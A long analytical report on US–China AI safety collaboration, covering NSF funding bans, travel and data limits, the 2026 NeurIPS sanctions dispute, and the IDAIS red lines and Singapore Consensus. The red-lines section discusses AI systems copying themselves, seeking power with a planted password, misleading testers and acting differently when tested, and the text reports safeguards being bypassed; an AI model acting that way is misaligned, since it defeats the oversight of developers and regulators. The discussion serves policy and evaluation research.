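A researcher who may explain a method to a Chinese colleague may still be barred from developing it with him on a federal grant. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, announced a full ban on work with restricted institutions in July 2026, to replace case-by-case approval. The ban draws on lists kept by several departments, including the Entity List. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) sets out the terms. Grants may not fund research with a listed institution or its employees, and a project's senior staff may not hold posts there or take its money. Applicants must certify that they comply, and a false certification could expose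 them to a federal lawsuit. NSF planned to introduce the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026.

Accounts differ on how far the ban reaches. *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the journal Science for the view that the ban prohibits any interaction with employees of listed institutions. Mondaq reads the ban as prohibiting senior staff from working with those employees on NSF-funded research. Under that reading, an NSF-funded professor could still attend a Track II dialogue, or use a foundation's money to write a paper with a scholar at a listed university. Mondaq's reading is closer to the announced terms, but a university lawyer who is unsure may advise against both activities.

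The lists also change quickly. In mid-July the Chinese medical website 丁香园 found no listing for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities under their own names (*多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规*, 2026). On 23 July the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list of institutions engaging in "problematic activities," according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). That list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese. Fudan had hosted a meeting with the Safe AI Forum four months earlier. A joint project takes longer than that to plan and fund, so a partner who is acceptable at the start may be off limits by the time the grant arrives.

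In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with listed institutions or risk losing future research money. The Pentagon did not name the universities, but Fox News reported that they included MIT and Berkeley, according to Global Times' *Pentagon orders 30 universities to scrutinize ties with Chinese research partners* (2026). A broader proposal from the White House budget office, published in May, would bar federally funded collaboration with entire "countries of concern." If the government adopted it in that form, being absent from the lists would no longer help a Chinese university. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that some academics fear a "near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities.

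### Travel and data

Visas have been another obstacle for Chinese researchers. In 2020 President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to bodies that support China's "military-civil fusion," and the Biden administration kept the rule. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. The threat can affect even people whose visas are never revoked, because a doctoral student who fears losing her place may choose another country or avoid a trip home.

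China has tightened its own travel limits on the people American safety researchers would most like to meet. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban such visits. By May 2026 top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Some of them had previously only had to report their plans. In September Bloomberg reported that Beijing had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the number of people affected is unknown.

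New Chinese border rules also took effect on 15 September 2026. They allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking the law in ways that threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The science agreement's article on exit bans offers little protection because it says only what the governments "should" avoid and covers only activities under the agreement. A DeepSeek engineer who wants to discuss safety tests at a private workshop in California has to rely on his government's approval.

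Meeting in China, as the nuclear specialists did after 2013, avoids some of these problems, but participants still cannot take all data home freely. China's Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules require an organization to get official clearance before sending abroad data that the authorities class as important. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China exempted data from academic cooperation that contains neither personal information nor important data. A table of test scores would probably qualify, but records of how real users tried to misuse a chatbot, which would be more useful for designing safeguards, might not. The United States restricts data too. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China from its controlled-access databases.

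### Theft, unequal openness and lawful work

The Pentagon says its audits defend against "unauthorized technology transfers, intellectual property theft and adversarial exploitation." Safety research raises these concerns too. The order to Anthropic reportedly followed a warning that researchers had bypassed its models' safeguards and exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Finding such a bypass is ordinary safety work, but the unpublished details would also be useful to an intelligence service. The government therefore had a good reason to keep some people away from the models, even if the order was much too broad.

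American officials also have grounds to complain about unequal openness. The old science agreement called for the two sides to share inventions fairly, but a Chinese regulation gave the Chinese side ownership of improvements made in China, according to China IPR. The United States brought a World Trade Organization case in 2018, and China revised the regulation the next year. A 1986 Chinese rule still requires Chinese scholars abroad to tell their embassy about potential patents in certain circumstances. China IPR adds that a loose Chinese translation of the 2024 agreement could let Chinese officials restore the old ownership terms through minor rules.

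The evidence that restrictions harm lawful research is fairly strong for science as a whole. CSIS reports that joint American and Chinese publications have fallen since 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. American scientists did not replace the lost partners, and several studies found that productivity fell, including in fields unrelated to national security. The pandemic also reduced contact, but it can't easily explain the whole decline, because China's collaboration with the European Union kept growing. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI safety, which has far fewer joint papers.

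Rules based on lists of institutions seem especially poorly suited to safety work. They are easy to apply, and they make sense when the worry is that a partner will pass whatever it learns to the military. But they take no account of the research topic. An NSF-funded researcher could post a blank form for reporting safety tests, and anyone at Fudan could download it. Under the ban, she could not spend grant money working with a Fudan colleague to check whether their two teams complete it the same way. If they tested only open-weight models with published methods, the ban seems unlikely to protect any secrets.

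## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of 2026

Lists of institutions also caused trouble at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest yearly meetings in machine learning. Researchers submit papers, volunteers review them, and researchers whose papers are accepted present them in December. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, up from just under 9,500 in 2020, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Companies also recruit there. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a booth at the 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

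The foundation that runs NeurIPS is a California nonprofit, so American sanctions law applies to it even when the conference meets abroad. In March 2026 the foundation told authors that this law excluded far more institutions than it did. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and the foundation apologized within the week.

### From the handbook to the apology

On Monday, 23 March, the foundation published its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers. According to the handbook, American law prohibited providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so NeurIPS could not accept papers from those institutions. The handbook identified them only through a link to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the U.S. Treasury office that administers financial sanctions. The tool searches several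 lists at once. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that these lists contain dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

Earlier conferences had similar limits, but organizers usually applied them case by case, just before publishing an accepted paper, according to a Caixin report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*. Under the new handbook, a paper from a sanctioned institution would not be reviewed.

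On Wednesday, 25 March, the China Computer Federation (CCF), an academic society, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it. The CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. The threat was serious because Chinese universities use the list in deciding promotions, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation announced that it would drop NeurIPS from its own list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which The Standard describes as the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic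 exchanges."

Some scientists acted on their own. Several in China turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews of a batch of papers. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) mentions two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles and a professor in Illinois who refused to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced that she would not review either.

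On Friday, 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for money to travel to NeurIPS and offered the money for other meetings instead (*Statement*, 2026). It also ruled that papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 would not count as representative work in applications for CAST projects. Soon afterward, NeurIPS apologized on X, Baptista reported for Reuters.

NeurIPS (2026) explained that the search tool covered a much broader set of restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The organizers changed the link and rewrote the policy.

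The Chinese boycott probably affected how quickly the foundation gave up part of its policy. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned online analysis, reports that more than 20,000 people reviewed papers in 2025. Organizers who lose many reviewers in spring cannot easily replace them by summer. But researchers outside China were also objecting, and the foundation had posted a vague reply on X the day before CAST withdrew its money. The foundation also had little reason to resist, since the law did not require that part of the policy.

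### Which list binds the conference

OFAC's strictest list names Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Americans and American organizations must freeze the assets of anyone on this list and may not do business with them, including by providing services. A second list covers companies that the U.S. government links to China's military industry. It only bars Americans from trading in those companies' securities, so they may still review papers by the companies' engineers.

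According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were on the securities list. The search tool showed names from both lists together, and the handbook did not distinguish between them. As a result, a rule about buying shares seemed to bar Huawei engineers from submitting machine learning papers.

Press reports added to the confusion. Caixin reported that Huawei, SMIC and several other Chinese companies were on the SDN list. If they were, the foundation's mistake would have made no difference to them, which is hard to reconcile with the apology. Yicai Global (2026) reported instead that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a list the Treasury tool does not cover. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on that list, so its staff could probably have submitted papers even under the first version of the handbook.

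The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one. It expressly admits institutions on OFAC's other lists. But it mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department.

The number of Chinese researchers the narrower rule still excludes is less clear. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, while The Wire China describes the list as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Both could be roughly right, because many of these entities may have nothing to do with AI research.

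The word "affiliated" could cause more trouble, because the policy does not explain whether it covers a student who once interned at a company on the list. A doctoral student in the United States told Caixin that finding work there had become harder because of an internship at a Chinese institution that the U.S. government later sanctioned.

### Whether peer review is a service

NeurIPS treats peer review as a service that it may not provide to an SDN, but the law is less certain. In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission before editing papers from countries under a trade embargo. The reversal allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many journals, to keep reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Caixin reports that OFAC left open whether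 an American could substantially rewrite a paper for a sanctioned author or write one with them.

That decision only partly helps NeurIPS, because it concerned authors in certain countries, not people whom the Treasury had sanctioned by name. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes two other arguments for allowing review. The first is that American sanctions law exempts the import and export of information, though the exemption more clearly covers a finished paper than work to improve a draft. The second is that OFAC accepted in a 2024 legal settlement that sanctioned people could speak at certain public conferences. OFAC attached conditions, including a ban on technical assistance from the organizers, which a reviewer may be giving by suggesting a better experiment. No court has decided the question, according to the same analysis.

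Anonymous, volunteer peer review seems far removed from the business dealings that sanctions are meant to stop. But the foundation could face penalties if it misjudges what sanctions allow, so its caution about SDNs is understandable. In The Transmitter, Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, reasonably asked the organizers to disclose whether they had requested an exemption from OFAC.

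A similar dispute arose in 2019, when IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. The CCF reacted much as it did in 2026. The rules at issue were export controls, which exempt fundamental research, and the dispute ended when the Commerce Department clarified that these controls did not restrict peer review. In 2026 OFAC issued no such clarification, so the foundation had to reinterpret its duties by itself.

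*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* concludes that the 2026 solution is more fragile because the foundation could change its mind again. This seems too pessimistic about Huawei. The securities list gives the foundation no legal reason to exclude the company, and the organizers have now publicly admitted this. The greater danger is that the Treasury adds a large Chinese company or university to the SDN list. Under the corrected policy, its researchers would immediately lose access to NeurIPS, even if they worked only on safety.

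Some researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. Meeting in Sydney means participants don't need an American visa, but it doesn't solve the sanctions problem. A foundation registered in another country would have more freedom, but its American reviewers and officers would still have to obey American sanctions.

### After the apology

In the days after the apology, CAST issued a second notice, which 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reports in detail. CAST still would not fund travel to the conference, although scholars could pay for themselves or find other funds. Researchers with a 2026 paper could now ask the relevant national society to assess it, and CAST would use that assessment to decide whether to recognize the paper. Papers from earlier conferences would count as before, and CAST left its rules for 2027 open. There is no sign that it has since gone back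 to recognizing the 2026 papers automatically.

The second notice also described submission as a scholar's legitimate right and said CAST would not connect it with politics or morals. But in April, a Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, because they feared that others would consider it "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. By then, CAST and other national bodies had approached the organizers of Chinese AI conferences about making those meetings more competitive.

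Submissions closed in May. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a breakdown by country, so it is hard to tell how many Chinese researchers stayed away. The main meeting runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, and reliable attendance figures will have to wait until it is over. Some early signs suggest that the conference has kept its Chinese ties:

- The organizing committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and, from the Chinese company Ant Group, a chair of the track for evaluations and datasets.
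- Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, is to give an invited talk in Sydney. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), no serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute has given one before.

But senior researchers may feel safer taking part than young lecturers who need a promotion. NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, well up on the previous year, but the total could have grown even if Chinese researchers had submitted fewer.

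In 2026 the CCF downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from its A category to B. Chinese researchers still sent more than 4,000 papers to that year's meeting in Bremen, Germany, over 60 percent of the total. 雷峰网 concludes that people may overestimate how much CCF ratings influence submissions. This is plausible, but the article does not give the Chinese total for earlier years, and the comparison with NeurIPS is rough because a lower rating is much milder than a call for a boycott.

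China had 669 registered participants for Bremen, the most of any country, but 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer in the halls. Bo An, a vice chair of the program committee, largely blamed visa refusals at the German consulate in Guangzhou for the absences. If something similar happens in Sydney, Chinese authors could be well represented in the published papers even though few are there to meet other researchers.

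### How much joint research there is to lose

Researchers working in China now make up a large part of NeurIPS. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research center, traced the careers of 10,280 authors, about 40 percent of those with a paper at the 2025 conference. Of this sample, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). In 2022 the shares were 27 percent and 46 percent. The sample includes only authors who kept structured online profiles, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, so the exact shares are uncertain.

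Other counts show a similar pattern. China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis by AI World cited in The Wire China. 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變* reports that institutions in mainland China accounted for 43.7 percent of accepted papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and American institutions for 31.9 percent. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of NeurIPS papers at only 12 to 15 percent, but it gives no method for this estimate, which looks too low beside the other figures.

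Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications spanning 25 years and found that AI collaboration between American and Chinese researchers peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren, a New York University computer scientist who was communications chair of the 2025 conference, told The Wire China that he now saw "very few, if any" such collaborations. He said people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

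Most American safety papers have no foreign author, so Ren's impression can be correct even though Bucknall and colleagues found that China is the Americans' most frequent foreign partner.

A complete break would therefore end relatively few joint safety papers. American safety researchers would probably lose more if Chinese colleagues stopped reviewing their work and presenting at conferences Americans attend. If researchers working in China had all left NeurIPS, the conference would have lost two in five authors in the Carnegie China sample. Papers from China might still appear online or at Chinese meetings, but Americans would have fewer chances to question the people who wrote them.

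Such meetings may matter more in future because more Chinese researchers now stay in China. Among authors in the sample with a first degree from China, 69 percent worked there, up from 57 percent in 2022. Older researchers often got to know American colleagues by studying abroad. Zhilin Yang, for example, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before he co-founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI. A researcher who has never left China may first meet American colleagues at a conference. The older ties will not vanish soon, though. The share of researchers working in the United States who have a first degree from China has risen by four percentage points.

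### What a conference can carry

Published methods pass easily between the two countries. At the Sydney meeting, Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind is to speak about how reinforcement learning could make AI agents follow human instructions and weigh the long-term effects of their actions. An attendee from Beijing could try out these ideas on controllability at home without any agreement between governments. She could also read about them later, but attending lets her ask what failed before the published version worked.

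A conference also spreads rules for doing research. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires every author to complete the same checklist, which covers reproducibility, transparency and ethics. Authors should supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. Those who expose a security flaw in a system should follow its owner's procedures for reporting it, and those who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards. Reviewers must keep submissions confidential and may not use the ideas in them before publication. The organizers can reject or revoke a paper whose authors break the code of ethics.

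These rules apply equally at Tsinghua and Stanford, and thousands of researchers already work under them. A common form for reporting safety tests could start as an addition to the checklist. Reviewers in both countries could then learn to expect the same detail about how hard the testers had tried. I have found no better existing way to introduce such a form.

The checks behind the form would still be fairly weak. The organizers encourage authors to submit code but accept an explanation from those who cannot. Readers can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model, but with a closed model they have to trust the company that ran the test.

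Companies' unpublished practices are much harder to share at a conference. An American developer may know from experience which tests give false reassurance, or how its staff decided that a model was too dangerous to release. It is unlikely to tell a competitor's employee this in Sydney, even if American export controls and Chinese travel limits allow the conversation.

A conference can't commit laboratories to anything either. Authors speak for themselves, and the organizers control only papers and participation. An Alibaba researcher could present an excellent method for stopping a runaway agent, and reviewers could check the argument carefully, but neither would oblige Alibaba to build it into its next model.

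## Joint statements by scientists: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Singapore Consensus

Since 2023, some senior scientists from China and the West have made joint recommendations to governments on the most serious risks of AI, through the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Many of them also work with staff of Chinese and American companies on a longer document about research priorities. Its latest edition is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

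### How the dialogues work

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and has since become independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). According to IDAIS, the forum relies on foundations and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.2 million for the forum's policy work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*.

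Most participants are professors, heads of research institutes, or governance scholars, but a few come from companies. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research, and a researcher at Anthropic. Two staff members of the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology signed in Shanghai in 2025. No chief executive of a leading American developer signed any of the first four statements.

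The participants discuss the risks and then write a statement. In London they drafted and signed one within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The organizers' accounts do not explain how participants settle disputed wording, so outsiders can't tell which proposals met resistance. Signing doesn't seem to require attendance. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement of 2024, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that he apparently first visited China in 2025.

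After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their joint statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organizers write that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm," and mention no similar meeting with American officials. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, so the Chinese participants did not have to apply for American visas.

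### Five meetings

Nineteen people signed the first statement after a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text. The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models, and to make developers accept outside audits. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to define red lines, though they did not yet propose any, and wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

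Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on red lines for AI systems in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Under their statement, developers would have to show that a system would not cross these lines. A country would get access to global markets only if international auditors found its rules good enough.

The group met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 and worked on the institutions that might enforce such red lines. It met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Concordia AI observes that earlier statements had mostly described loss of control as a future danger, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and for research on systems that are safe by design.

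The London meeting was held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, three weeks after China's main science federation stopped funding travel to NeurIPS. Yao and Zhang still attended, which is good evidence that the series can survive a dispute between the two scientific communities, although a dispute over one conference's sanctions policy is a fairly mild test.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in both languages. The statement mainly concerns criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. The signatories predicted that within a year such people, even with very few resources, would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release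 and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact for this because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. On biological risks, they asked developers to research ways of filtering dangerous material out of training data, and asked governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

The London text does not mention red lines, model registration, or spending a third of research budgets on safety. Its proposals require less trust between the two governments. An American official who doubts that AI will ever escape human control may still worry about a terrorist with a capable model, and so may a Chinese official who suspects American motives. Much of the proposed work is also coordination as Bucknall and colleagues use the term, since each leading country would build its own capacity to test models. Unlike the proposed exchange of information about cyber threats,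 that work could continue after a break in contact.

### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five things that AI systems should never do or be able to do. The signatories called the list incomplete and asked for methods to test each item. Such methods matter because two laboratories cannot share a red line if each measures something different.

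No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems at least as capable as itself, without "explicit human approval and assistance." To test copying, a laboratory could put an agent on a sealed network with its own parameters and some spare machines, then record whether it finds the files, moves them, and starts a working copy. To test improvement, the laboratory could ask the agent to train a model as good as itself and note how much human help it needed. It is unclear what counts as approval, such as whether a manager who approves a month of automated research has approved every model that comes out of it. Copying is also a problem for open-weight models because their parameters are already online, so an agent might need only ordinary computer skills to download and start another copy of itself.

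The signatories wrote that no AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence." This rule concerns conduct, so a laboratory would have to watch what a system does, both in tests and after release. It might give an agent a long office task, leave an administrator's password in a file, and count how often the agent uses the password when the task doesn't call for it. The word "unduly" makes the rule hard to apply, since an agent also gains power when it asks for and gets wider access that it needs. Two laboratories could agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it broke the rule.

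Under the rule on weapons, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. Researchers can measure such help with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model, another attempts it with only the internet, and the researchers compare the results. The signatories did not specify how much help is substantial or who should be in the groups. The choice of participants matters because a model might help a student a great deal and an experienced virologist hardly at all. The London signatories, who included all four founders of the series, cited controlled studies in which models gave "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols. A protocol is not a weapon design, so these studies do not show that a model broke the Beijing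 rule, though someone who read the rule strictly could say that one did. The reference to the conventions is puzzling because they bind states, not AI systems.

The signatories also ruled out systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A laboratory could test whether an agent breaks into a replica of a company's network and disables anything without help, but it would have to guess how much the same attack would cost a real company with its own defenders. Someone also has to choose a target and start the agent, and the wording does not make clear whether the attack still counts as autonomous. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that Anthropic reported the misuse of its model in 2025 for a set of largely automated attacks. On a plain reading, some systems may already have crossed this line. Yet the London signatories asked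 for testing, restricted access and delayed release, much milder measures than the immediate shutdown the Ditchley Park signatories had wanted.

Deception is the hardest item to test. A system should not be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. A laboratory can check whether a model behaves differently when it seems to recognize a test. It can also use elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do, for example by retraining it to use an ability it seemed to lack. If the ability then appears, the earlier result was wrong. If it doesn't, the laboratory still can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the retraining was too weak. The word "consistently" also leaves a gap, because a model might mislead its testers only once, but on the most important test.

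The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception all concern what a system is able to do, so testers have to decide whether to leave its safeguards on. A chatbot that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it once someone gets around the refusal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute distinguishes a model from a system, which can include content filters. By that definition, a filtered chatbot might comply with the rules even if the model inside it does not. This argument is weak for an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards.

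### What the signatories mean by controllability

The statements suggest that the signatories consider a system controllable if people can stop it, it cannot copy or upgrade itself without permission, and it cannot hide its capabilities from them. The rules on copying, power and deception protect these conditions. The rules on weapons and cyberattacks mostly guard against human misuse, since a model that writes attack code at a criminal's request is still under human control.

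The Ditchley Park demand that developers shut down every copy of a model is a high standard. The owner of a closed model can switch off its servers, but nobody can find and delete every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By this standard, an open-weight model is uncontrollable from the day of its release, however well it obeys each user. This is a problem for Chinese developers such as Z.ai, which release open-weight models. The London signatories addressed it by focusing on the period before release. They thought a delay was especially important for open-weight models because their release is irreversible.

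The Singapore Consensus defines control differently, as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary, so it treats limits built in during training as a separate subject. Chinese officials were using the term before the Beijing red lines. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists controllability beside safety, reliability and fairness, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) repeats these four aims. An official who speaks of controllable AI may mean that people can stop the system or that the state can supervise the companies that build it. American participants would probably accept the first meaning much more readily.

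### The Venice proposals

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in 2024, asked states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their wider competition over AI. American rules have since moved in the opposite direction. For example, the National Science Foundation's 2026 ban on work with listed institutions applies to all research topics, including safety.

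Each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to serious AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on incident reports, contingency plans, and tripwires, which are warning signs that require a response. The body could eventually enforce the rules by limiting access to markets. Decoupling weakens this penalty because it depends on trade. A Chinese company that American rules already keep from buying advanced chips has less to lose from further exclusion.

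Under the safety assurance framework, regulators would set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check the safety case, and a state could forbid further training or release until outside experts approved. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut a model down safely if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover. Countries could write different rules as long as they recognized each other's results.

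Two published versions of this text differ on what a safety case must do. The IDAIS version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. In the version Gardels prints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the developer shows a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner." A developer might meet the quantitative standard with test statistics alone, while the other version requires some explanation of why the system is safe. The difference matters because explainability gets little attention elsewhere in the early statements.

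The third proposal was for international funds to pay for research on AI safety and verification. Researchers would look for ways to check a developer's test results, and perhaps another state's claims, without exposing secrets. Gardels' version sets the target for these funds at a third of all AI research and development, and the IDAIS version at "a significant fraction." This was the most practical proposal for governments that distrust each other, because researchers could begin before any treaty existed.

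Futurism called the Venice statement relatively vague about what the risks are and how they would arise. The criticism is a little unfair, since the signatories referred readers to the Beijing list. But the statement did not specify which officials would sit on the new body or what would count as a tripwire.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is closer to laboratory work than the Dialogues' statements are. Singapore's government organized conferences in April 2025 and on 18 and 19 May 2026, and each produced an edition. Three lead writers, from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, draft the text from published research agendas, and conference participants comment on it over several rounds. The document has no signatories, but the 2026 edition names more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all in their individual capacities.

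The American contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Chinese contributors include people at Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Fudan. Several of these Chinese institutions are on at least one U.S. restriction list, but their staff still helped write the document. Other contributors come from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. No one is listed from the U.S. government's testing center.

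The 2025 edition divided safety research into three areas:

- risk assessment, which covers how to measure dangerous abilities and estimate their effects;
- development, which covers how to specify what a system should do, build it, and check that it meets the specification;
- control, which covers monitoring and intervention once the system exists.

The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures that the other work does not prevent. Its contributors explain that growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The edition defines verification in the engineering sense, as showing that a system meets its specification. A developer could do this privately, without convincing anyone else. The edition addresses how to convince outsiders partly under hardware mechanisms that would let companies or states prove they had kept a commitment.

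The Singapore Consensus also identifies "areas of mutual interest," research and information that competitors can share with very little risk to themselves. Examples are some verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, evaluations, and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It compares these competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison works well for thresholds, because a company can publish the test score at which it would stop a release without revealing how to train a better model. It works less well for detailed evaluation results, which, like a completed reporting form, may be too sensitive to share.

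Several of the priorities could become shared practice. The contributors want testers to document the exact system and test setup, because a model's tools, memory and surrounding software can change the result. These details would make up much of a common reporting form. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, drawing on practices that leading developers described. Interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent partway through a task, falls under controllability. The main report also asks researchers to keep models' written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it, which is a modest kind of explainability. The contributors admit that practice is more mature for some of the ten principles than for others, and that work on multi-agent systems is still research.

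### The International AI Safety Report

The Singapore agenda is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, a series of evidence surveys that Bengio chairs. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain commissioned the series, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole.

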